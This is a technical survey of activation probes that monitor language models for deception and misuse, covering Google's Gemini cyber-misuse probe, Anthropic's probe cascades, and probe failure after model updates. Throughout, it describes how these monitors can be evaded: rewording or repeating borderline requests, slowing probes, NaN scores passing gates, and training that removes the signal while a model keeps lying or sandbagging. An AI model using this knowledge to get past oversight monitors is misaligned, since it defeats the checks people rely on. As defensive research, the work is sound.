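A lie detector can be useful even if the model never uses the signal that the detector picks up. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope for lie detectors, in which a probe is one of several auditing tools and may respond to something that is only correlated with lying. The strong hope is that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, which they consider well out of reach for current methods.

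Requiring an alarm to use a causal direction can make it worse. In Galeone and colleagues' experiment with invented places, the direction that controlled refusals had an AUROC of only about 0.7 as a detector, compared with 1.000 for the direction that did not control them.

The weak hope depends on the correlation persisting in use. Tests should therefore vary the wording, the format and the reason for the deception, and should include models that deceive without being instructed to. After deployment, auditing a sample of cases can show whether the correlation still holds. The correlation is most likely to fail when someone optimizes against the score, such as by using the probe as a training reward, because training can remove a signal that isn't needed for the deception and leave the deception in place.

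A correlation must also be enough to support the decision. A high score is a reasonable basis for sending a transcript to a reviewer, who can look for other evidence. Clearing a model because its scores are low is much riskier. A company using the sandbagging probe from the ICML study could have cleared a model that sandbags without mentioning sandbagging.

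## Google's misuse probes for Gemini

Screening users' requests for misuse is easier for a probe than detecting deception, because the evidence is usually in the request itself. A language model could make the same judgement by reading the request, but running one on all traffic would be expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probe costs less than 1/10,000 as much to run as a language-model classifier.

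Google built the probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It uses the activations at one layer, halfway through the model, and does not examine the model's answer. Misuse is hard to detect in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, a student may ask how a famous breach happened, and a programmer may ask for a list of the weaknesses in their own code.

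This probe was tested against expert labels, not a causal audit. Cybersecurity specialists selected and labelled the short attacks and the short harmless security questions. The probe's error rates therefore measure how often it disagrees with those labels, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of the labels are wrong.

### The data and the weighted error

Kramár and colleagues left several kinds of input out of training, to see how the probe copes with material it has not met.

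| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations over several messages | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary long inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks spread over several messages | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
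| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Automatically rewritten attacks | No | No | Yes |

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. The training mixture has 3,175 examples, only 41 of which are attacks spread over several messages. No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The ordinary short requests for training came from one Google product, and those for validation and testing came from another. The validation requests exclude coding, while the test requests are all about coding. The ordinary long inputs average more than 900,000 tokens because each surrounds a coding request with whole code repositories.

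The validation data serve to set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues choose the one that minimises

E = Σ w_i e_i / Σ w_i,

where e_i is the error rate on dataset i. The weight w_i is 50 for ordinary requests wrongly flagged, 5 for attacks missed and 2 for harmless security questions wrongly flagged. Since the validation data contain only ordinary short requests and short attacks, the threshold in effect minimises

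(50 × false positive rate + 5 × false negative rate) / 55.

Lowering the threshold reduces the error only if it removes more than ten percentage points of misses for each percentage point of false alarms it adds. For example, a threshold with 0.5% false alarms and 12% misses has an error of 1.55%, while a lower one with 0.7% false alarms and 9% misses has an error of 1.45%.

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1. At that weight, the probe design they eventually selected flagged 0.21% of ordinary short requests and missed 16.71% of short attacks. They considered the miss rate too high and raised the weight to 5, and the same design then flagged 0.7% of the requests and missed 8.58% of the attacks.

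### Why averaging fails on long inputs

A linear probe gives each token a score, w·x_j, and averages the scores over all n tokens:

f = (1/n) Σ w·x_j.

If k tokens belong to a harmful passage and score h each, and the others score b each, then

f = b + (k/n)(h − b).

In an invented example, a harmful passage is 40 tokens long, h = 4, b = −1 and the threshold is 0. If the prompt containing it is 50 tokens long, f is −1 + 0.8 × 5 = 3, and the probe flags the prompt. If the prompt is 900,000 tokens long, f is −0.9998, which is almost the same as a harmless prompt's score.

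An attention probe tries to solve this by giving important tokens more weight. In its simplest form, with a single head, the score is

f = Σ exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j).

Here y_j is the token's activation after a small neural network has transformed it, v determines the token's score, and q determines its weight. The weights help, but in a long enough input the harmless tokens still outweigh the harmful ones. Even if each harmful token in the example has 400 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful passage has a total weight of 16,000 against almost 900,000 for the rest of the input, so the score is about −0.91.

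If the probe takes the maximum, f = max_j v·y_j, the passage scores 4 however much text surrounds it. Kramár and colleagues' version, MultiMax, adds up the separate maxima for several learned vectors v. But every additional token is another chance for a stray high score. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt sets off a false alarm 0.005% of the time at 50 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000.

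The selected probe combines the two ideas. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and then takes the highest window:

v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j, for j = t − 9 to t, and f = max_t v̄_t,

where α_j is the token's weight and v_j its score. With equal weights, one stray token at 8 among nine at −1 gives a window average of −0.1, which stays below the threshold. Ten harmful tokens in a row at 4 give 4.

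| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Selected probe (highest window) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% |

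The measured errors match the arithmetic. Averaging misses almost every long attack, a plain maximum produces many false alarms, and the windowed design keeps both errors low. Nearly all the published miss rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test set of 231 attacks. The selected probe's 3.03% miss rate would then mean seven missed attacks, and its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 6%.

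Training on long inputs also solves the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive, partly because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the accelerators' memory. The attention probe trained this way had a weighted test error of 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. The new design therefore makes training less expensive without improving accuracy over training on long inputs.

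To compare designs fairly, Kramár and colleagues trained each one 100 times from different random starting points and kept the copy with the lowest validation error. When they repeated this selection on resampled results, the selected design beat both kinds of linear probe every time. It won only 51% of the time against a design found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score.

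AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and found one similar to MultiMax on its own. The score it optimized included some long inputs, so its probe's success on long attacks is weaker evidence of generalization than the selected probe's. Optimization pressure also inflated the validation results. Part of the early gain came from lucky random starting points, and the gain on the test data was smaller. When Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve their simulated attacks, it sometimes produced prompts that crashed the test servers, because the scoring rule counted a missing response as a success.

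### The shifts that remain hard

The test data includes shifts besides long inputs. The selected probe performs much worse on some of these, as do Google's language models when used as classifiers.

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
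| Automatically rewritten attacks missed | 42.46% | 20.65% | 33.87% |
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Short harmless security questions flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% | 13.11% |
| Weighted test error | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

The probe misses about one in twelve short attacks, but more than two in five once the attacks are rewritten automatically. More training data might help it catch attacks spread over several messages, because it had only 41 examples to learn from.

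A low miss rate can also be misleading by itself. The linear probe that uses the highest moving average missed 14.15% of the rewritten attacks and 5.41% of the attacks spread over several messages, far fewer than the selected probe. But it flagged 75.41% of the harmless security conversations, which would make it useless to anyone who works in security.

### Confident scores and uncertain ones

The probe does better than Flash on known jailbreaks and long attacks but worse on rewritten attacks. Google takes advantage of this difference with a cascade. It uses the probe's classification when the probe's score s is at or below a lower threshold τ₁ or at or above an upper threshold τ₂, and Flash's classification when s is in between.

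To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start from a gate in which Flash classifies every request. They then let the probe classify a growing share of requests from both ends of its score range, labeling the lowest scores harmless and the highest attacks. At each step, they extend the probe's share at the end that adds less error per Flash call avoided. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is right where Flash is wrong.

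The best cascade defers 8% of requests to Flash and has a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though an appendix to the same study lists the deferred share as about 3%. A cheaper setting also has a lower error than Flash alone, and its inference cost is about a fiftieth of Flash's.

The saving is well established, but the gain in accuracy is not. Most of the 95% intervals overlap, and the probe's intervals reflect variation across random starting points, while Flash's reflect variation across choices of test examples. Kramár and colleagues also drew the cost curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which makes its best point look somewhat better than it should.

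A confident mistake never reaches the language model. The cascade's miss rate is

P(s ≤ τ₁ | attack) + P(τ₁ < s < τ₂ | attack) × m,

where m is Flash's miss rate on the attacks it receives. If 6% of attacks score below τ₁, 10% fall between the thresholds and m is 20%, the cascade misses 6% + 2% = 8%. Replacing Flash with a perfect classifier would only reduce this to 6%. An attacker therefore has to fool only the probe, provided that the score falls low enough. In the same way, a harmless request that scores above τ₂ counts as an attack without a second opinion. To estimate the first term on live traffic, a company would need an audit sample of the requests that passed.

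An operator could get results between those of two pairs of thresholds by switching between the pairs at random. Kramár and colleagues advise against this for detecting misuse, because an attacker could repeat a request until the more lenient pair applied.

### One million requests

Suppose again that 100 of one million requests are harmful. The probe misses 8.58% of attacks, so it catches 91. It also flags 0.7% of harmless requests, which adds 6,999 false alarms, so only 1.3% of the flagged requests are attacks. The actual false alarm rate would depend on the product, since the 0.7% comes from coding requests.

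With the same numbers, lowering the threshold enough to flag another 0.1% of harmless requests adds 1,000 false alarms. Under Google's weights, this cancels out the benefit of catching one more percentage point of attacks, which here is a single attack. At this base rate, missing one attack is therefore weighted as about as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

In Google's cascade, requests with very high probe scores need no further check. An alternative is to have Flash check every request that the probe flags. Flash misses 8.58% of short attacks and flags 0.3% of ordinary requests, but how well the combination works depends on whether Flash and the probe make mistakes on the same requests.

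| Gate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Flagged requests that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 91 | 6,999 | 1.3% |
| Probe, then Flash, with unrelated mistakes | 84 | 21 | 80% |
| Probe, then Flash, with the same mistakes | 91 | 3,000 | 3% |

The real result is probably between these two cases, because a request that merely sounds like hacking can mislead both classifiers. In either case, the check removes more than half of the false alarms with about 7,000 calls to Flash instead of a million.

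A second stage also makes it reasonable to lower the probe's threshold, since a false alarm now leads to another check instead of a refusal. If a lower threshold made the probe miss only 2% of attacks and flag 5.5% of harmless requests, Flash would receive 98 attacks and about 55,000 harmless requests. If Flash's mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, it would catch 90 of those attacks and wrongly flag 165 of the harmless requests. That is almost as many attacks as the probe catches alone at its original threshold, with about a fortieth of the false alarms.

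### Anthropic's probe-based classifiers

Anthropic's researchers have also put a probe that needs little compute in front of a language model. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study by Hoagy Cunningham, Alwin Peng and colleagues, describes a probe whose score is the highest value of a moving average over the tokens. According to Kramár and colleagues, adding a language model behind it gave most of that model's accuracy with little more compute than the probe alone. Google tested a linear probe scored this way, and it flagged 13.55% of ordinary long inputs.

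*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that guards against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike Google's probe, it scores the whole exchange while the model writes its answer, so a request that looks harmless at first can still trigger it later. It also uses activations from every layer. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

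Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues first average the raw score z over 16 tokens to get z̄_t, then weight each token's training loss by

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_t′).

Tokens with low scores get little weight, so the probe can rate the opening paragraph as harmless with little penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty. The large penalty matters because a single alarm would block the rest of the answer.

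When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score combines both verdicts:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.15, and with a threshold of 0 the exchange continues. If the probe gives 4 instead, the result is 0.40, and the system blocks the exchange. A high probe score can block an exchange on its own in Google's cascade, but here the classifier must score the exchange first. An attack with a low probe score still gets through without the classifier checking it.

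Combining the verdicts helps because the probe's scores correlate less with the Haiku classifier's scores than another language-model classifier's scores do. The probe needs to be combined with another classifier because it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did.

Cunningham and colleagues evaluated the system on live traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated traffic passed the second check. They also paid people to attack this system and three earlier ones. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

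| System | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe's clear benefit is again lower compute, an eighth of what the cascade of two language models used. The refusal rate was slightly higher than that cascade's. Cunningham and colleagues call the probe-based system the most robust of the four, but a single vulnerability is too little evidence to rank it above the two-model cascade. At the two-model cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The comparison suggests that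 replacing the first-stage language model with a probe did not make the system much weaker.

The reference for Cunningham and colleagues' probe is even further from a causal audit than Google's. They trained the probe to reproduce the scores of another classifier, built from Claude Sonnet 4, which is itself a proxy for harm. Language models graded whether the attackers' answers were harmful.

### Probes on current models

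Anthropic still used this arrangement in September 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. The system then combines the probe's verdict with that of a separate language model to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges and simulated jailbreaks, with extra weight on long autonomous tasks, because it considers those the main route to widespread abuse.

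On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. The classifiers fired consistently on Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does, and reported no separate cybersecurity results for it. The reliability of this claim about the whole product depends on how often determined attackers can get past the classifiers. Anthropic describes jailbreaking these safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

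False alarms have led Anthropic to loosen its safeguards in another field, biology. In August 2026, it made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The model still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. In November, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 also has safeguards for cybersecurity and biology (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

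Google's study informed the probes that the company runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI's published design from 2025 also has two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the first as a fast classifier that determines whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology. The first stage of Anthropic's 2026 system looks for jailbreak attempts instead. A topic filter does not judge intent, so it is harder to evade by disguising intent, but it also sends harmless conversations, such as those about biology homework, to the second stage, which takes more compute.

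Operators also have to decide what happens when a probe fails to respond. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs probes while a model serves users. The operator can set a time limit and choose whether a request stops or continues unchecked when the probe exceeds it. Letting requests continue keeps the service running, but an attacker who found a way to slow the probe could bypass it. In vLLM, a common serving program, a stop also takes effect at least one token late, because the program schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests.

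Each new model needs a newly trained probe, and developers would like to know in advance how many labelled examples that will take. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 open models with between 32 and a million labels. They define a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. For Anthropic's 2026 probe design on Qwen2.5 models, with the task of telling true statements from false ones, the error roughly follows

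E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N), where E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22).

N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and D is the number of labels. The first term, E(N), is the error that remains however many labels the probe has, and it falls by about 14% each time the model's size doubles. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of 0.094 with 10,000 labels and 0.073 with 100,000. For a model with 72 billion parameters, it gives 0.076 with only 10,000 labels.

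The formula is a rough planning aid, since it is typically off by about 0.03 for this family of models. In tests across families, 72% of predictions for a larger model from smaller ones were within 0.02 of the measured error. Wu and Wei also predict only AUROC, so a developer still has to measure the miss rate at the threshold the gate will use.

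## Fixed probes after the model is updated

A developer who keeps an old probe for a new version of a model saves the work of labelling examples and training the probe again. The risk is that an update can change a model's activations without visibly changing its answers. Suppose one layer computes a number and the next layer multiplies it by 3. If training halves the number and raises the multiplier to 6, the output stays the same, but a probe that takes the number as its input receives values half as large.

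### Shifts, changes of scale and rotations

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. Harmless requests average (0, 0) and harmful ones (4, 0), and each number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A probe uses the first number as its score and flags requests that score above 2. The table shows what happens when an update adds 1 to the first number, halves both numbers, or rotates all activations by 60° around (0, 0). The rotation moves the harmful average to (4 cos 60°, 4 sin 60°) = (2, 3.46).

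| Update | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| Shift | 1 | 5 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 0.998 |
| Halving | 0 | 2 | under 0.01% | 50% | 0.998 |
| Rotation | 0 | 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.921 |

Changing the threshold to 3 after the shift, or to 1 after the halving, brings both error rates back to 2.3%. After the rotation, even the best threshold misclassifies 15.9% of each class, because the probe ignores the second number, which now accounts for most of the difference between the classes. A probe with weights (0.5, 0.87) would be as accurate as the old one was before the rotation.

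AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it does not change when all of a probe's scores are shifted or rescaled. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) simulated a shift that left AUROC unchanged while accuracy at a fixed threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the loss when the signal weakened relative to the noise, as it does in the rotation example.

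### The June 2026 staleness study

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested fixed probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes monitored four properties: whether a request is harmful, whether a text contains personal information, whether a situation is high-stakes, and whether an alarming-sounding request is actually unsafe (the refusal monitor).

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Three were LoRA fine-tunings, which leave the original weights unchanged and train small extra matrices called adapters. One adapter was trained for following instructions, one for safety and one for removing personal information. Three more updates merged these same adapters into the weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on a model already quantized to 4 bits.

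Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, using different subsamples of the training data, and tested them before and after each update. That makes 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 test cells, of which Duan completed 2,520. The others needed quantized versions of Gemma that nobody had published.

Duan set the criteria before the full run. A big drop was a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure was an AUROC below 0.70 after the update. Only probes with a starting AUROC of at least 0.75 counted.

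| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, INT8 or NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

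Quantization did little damage to the probes, while fine-tuning caused a big drop in probe performance in almost half the cells. This difference appeared in both models. Merging an adapter made practically no difference, so the damage comes from the change in the weights and not from how the company serves the model. The fine-tuning cells come from only eight training runs, four per model, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 1,680 independent cells.

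| Monitored property | AUROC before | Median change | Big drops | Failures | Median change in detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 points |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 points |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 points |

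Probes for personal information degraded most, measured by AUROC. A third of the cells in this table cover quantization, which caused only 16 big drops, so fine-tuning alone must have caused big drops in at least 82% of the personal-information cells. Those probes also started closest to the failure line, and some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the model handles personal information. But at a strict 1% false positive rate, detection rates fell more for the high-stakes and harmfulness probes. The refusal probes were the most stable, even though some of the fine-tuning targeted refusals.

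The updated model usually still contained the information that the old probes had detected. Duan trained new probes on the updated model in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The old probes had failed because the update changed how the model represented that information, as in the rotation example.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also trained models to predict the drop in each cell before anyone tested the updated model. Their inputs included the type of update, the monitored property, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the geometry of the original activations. For a family of updates missing from the training data, the predictor's rank correlation with the true drops was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen model, the figures were 0.67 and 0.64, a smaller improvement than Duan had required in advance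 to count as success.

A developer with time to retest only 30% of the probes could choose them using the ranking and find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than with the alternatives Duan tried. But a correlation of about 0.7 is too weak to exempt any probe from testing.

### Realignment without labels

Since the information has mostly moved, a developer can try to move it back:

1. Collect prompts that play no part in the later test. They need no labels.
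2. Run the old and the updated model on each prompt, and save both activations, h and h′, at the probe's layer.
3. Fit a matrix A that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one, for example by minimising the sum of ‖Ah′ − h‖² over the prompts.
4. For each new request, multiply the updated model's activation by A and give the result to the old probe.

In the rotation example, A would rotate every activation back by 60°, taking (2, 3.46) to (4, 0). The developer must keep the old model, or at least its activations on the chosen prompts, until A is fitted.

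Duan tried realignment on 216 cells. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. The standard for a repair was lenient, since a probe had only to regain half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. The actual recoveries were much better. Personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Random rotations and deliberately mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse, so the improvement came from matching the two models.

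A probe still needs to be tested after an update, even when the activations before and after match closely. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), which studied probes moved between different models, found that better alignment between activations did not mean better probe transfer.

### Thresholds that stop fitting

Duan's criteria use AUROC, so they would miss a pure shift in the probe's scores. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept both the probe and its threshold fixed. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then ran 18 tests on public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. None of the 18 tests met Duan's criteria for a big drop or a failure.

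The false positive rate rose most when the base version of Mistral-7B became a chat model, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. After an update from one Mistral chat model to the next, false alarms became much rarer, but the share of harmful prompts detected also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. Seven of the ten increases in the false positive rate come from tests in which chat models processed raw text without their usual chat format, which may have affected their size.

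Most of the damage came from a shift or change of scale in the probes' scores. In 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer, the new average and standard deviation of the scores on harmless prompts accounted for the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine tests, so that a 1% target, for example, gave between 0.98% and 1.02%.

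Realignment was less reliable for this purpose. With one way of fitting A, the false positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. When A could only rotate or reflect the activations, this happened in 13 of 27 tests. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore also check its threshold.

### Larger models and deeper retraining

Duan's 111 repairs involved small adapters on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, so they do not show that realignment works on much larger models or after extensive retraining. No realignment matrix can restore a distinction that retraining has removed from a layer.

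Some evidence suggests that unrepaired probes can still work after heavier changes to the model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe prompts on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied them unchanged to chat versions and to versions fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger reasoning model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

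If rotation by an angle θ were the only change, the probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between classes. For the reasoning versions, that would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's output. The angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe on the updated model.

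This result is encouraging, but probes for personal information might do much worse. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound alarming. Duan used the same set for the refusal monitor, which was the most stable of the four monitors. The experiment also gives no evidence about realignment, because the old probes still worked.

The first round of training that turns a base model into an assistant may affect a fixed probe more than later rounds do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the directions that probes use to detect whether a model recognises a test. The base model's direction was about 44° from those of the later versions in the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, and about 34° in the one with 32 billion. The later versions' directions were within 4° of one another. Shire and Kim's results fit this pattern, since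 the four later training steps they tested changed the false positive rate by at most 22%. Training against the probe's own score is different because it can push harmful cases across the probe's fixed boundary.

Replacing the model entirely requires another approach, because the old and new activations may differ in length. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed example inputs. Rotating all the activations together leaves these angles unchanged. When probes trained on the angles were applied to a different model, they kept on average at least 85% of their AUROC's margin over chance (0.5). At exactly 85%, an AUROC of 0.95 would become 0.88. Some transfers failed even though the new model's activations still contained the information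 the probe needed.

### The same input under different precision or batching

A probe's score can change even when nobody changes the model. Serving software processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. The order matters because computers round the results. For example, bf16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. If the computer rounds after each addition, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

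Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect in September 2026 on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The experiments used batches of 4, 8 and 16 inputs and three number formats, the 32-bit fp32 and the 16-bit bf16 and fp16. The 768 probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not.

Changing only the batch size in bf16 moved the activations of the two larger models by about 1%. But across all the changes of batch size and format, only 0.076% of the probes' decisions at the last token of the prompt changed, and no probe's accuracy there moved by more than 0.47 percentage points.

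By the 20th generated token, 2.76% of the decisions had changed, mostly because the text had changed. In bf16, using a different batch size changed that token in 25% of cases. Across all the changes tested, decisions differed in 12.9% of cases where the generated tokens differed, compared with 0.15% where they matched. In fp32, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 decisions.

The changes went in both directions about equally often, so most of them did not show up in accuracy, which moved by an average of only 0.31 points at the 20th token. The correlation between scores from two runs was 1.000 at the prompt and still 0.96 at the 20th token.

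Near a threshold, these small differences can change whether a request passes. If the threshold is 0.80 and scores vary by 0.002 between runs, a request that scores 0.801 may pass on the next attempt, but one that scores 0.95 will not. If a borderline request has a 50% chance of passing each time, an attacker who sends it five times has a 97% chance of getting through at least once. A cascade with two thresholds, like Google's, reduces this risk. An operator can decide how far apart to set the thresholds by rerunning a few hundred requests at the batch sizes used in service and measuring how much the scores vary. Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive than the probes in the study.

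Changing the number format can also break a probe. In fp16, Gemma-3-4B produced activations above the format's maximum of 65,504, and most of the stored results became "not a number" (NaN). A probe score computed from NaN values is also NaN, and in most programming languages, checking whether NaN exceeds a threshold returns false. A gate that blocks only scores above a threshold would therefore let those requests through, so it should treat an invalid score as an alarm.

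### New validation or a quick check

For a quick check, the developer runs stored prompts through the changed model and compares the error rates at the existing threshold with the old ones. The prompts should include harmful ones, because harmless prompts alone would not reveal the rotation in the two-number example. Detecting that the false-positive rate has halved takes several thousand harmless prompts. With a 1% target, a probe flags about ten of 1,000 fresh harmless prompts, and chance alone produces five or fewer flags about 7% of the time. A new validation repeats the original evaluation on every kind of input the gate will receive and sets a new threshold.

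If the probe uses only the prompt, a quick check is enough after a change in batch size or number format. If it uses generated text, the developer should generate the text again and count how many of the probe's decisions change. Quantization also needs only a quick check at first, but 4-bit quantization needs more care. Varshney found that it rotated a small model's refusal direction by about 15°, and detected no rotation at 8 bits. Merging an adapter that has already passed validation is also low-risk.

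A fixed probe needs a new validation after any fine-tuning of the model, even with a small adapter, and after any new release. Duan's results justify this for fine-tuning, and Shire and Kim's for new releases. A smaller change also requires a new validation if the quick check finds that either error rate has moved substantially.

Validating a fixed probe on the updated model takes much less work when the labels describe the prompts, because a request for malware keeps its label when the model changes. Labels for deception depend on the model's own behaviour, so the developer has to collect and label new responses. Duan, Tsatsos, and Shire and Kim all used labelled prompts, so their results don't show whether deception probes still work after an update.

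The developer has to test the model's own safeguards separately. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fixed probes could still identify harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning, even though the model had become less likely to refuse them.

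## Training a model against its own probe

A developer with a good deception probe may be tempted to use it in training, by rewarding the model for answers that the probe rates as honest. Training then directly optimizes the model to score well on the probe. The usual warning against this is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart for a remark he made about monetary policy in 1975. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

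Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens, often several at once:

- Regressional: selecting for high proxy scores also selects for the proxy's errors, as when a developer keeps the model version with the lowest deception score.
- Extremal: extreme scores occur under conditions where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Long training can produce activations unlike any on which the probe learned.
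- Causal: an intervention changes the proxy without changing the goal, as when heart-rhythm drugs suppressed extra beats and more patients died. Deleting a probe's direction from the activations removes the signal, but the model may go on lying.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the proxy, as when an attacker rewords a request to get past a misuse probe.

### Why the highest scores contain the most error

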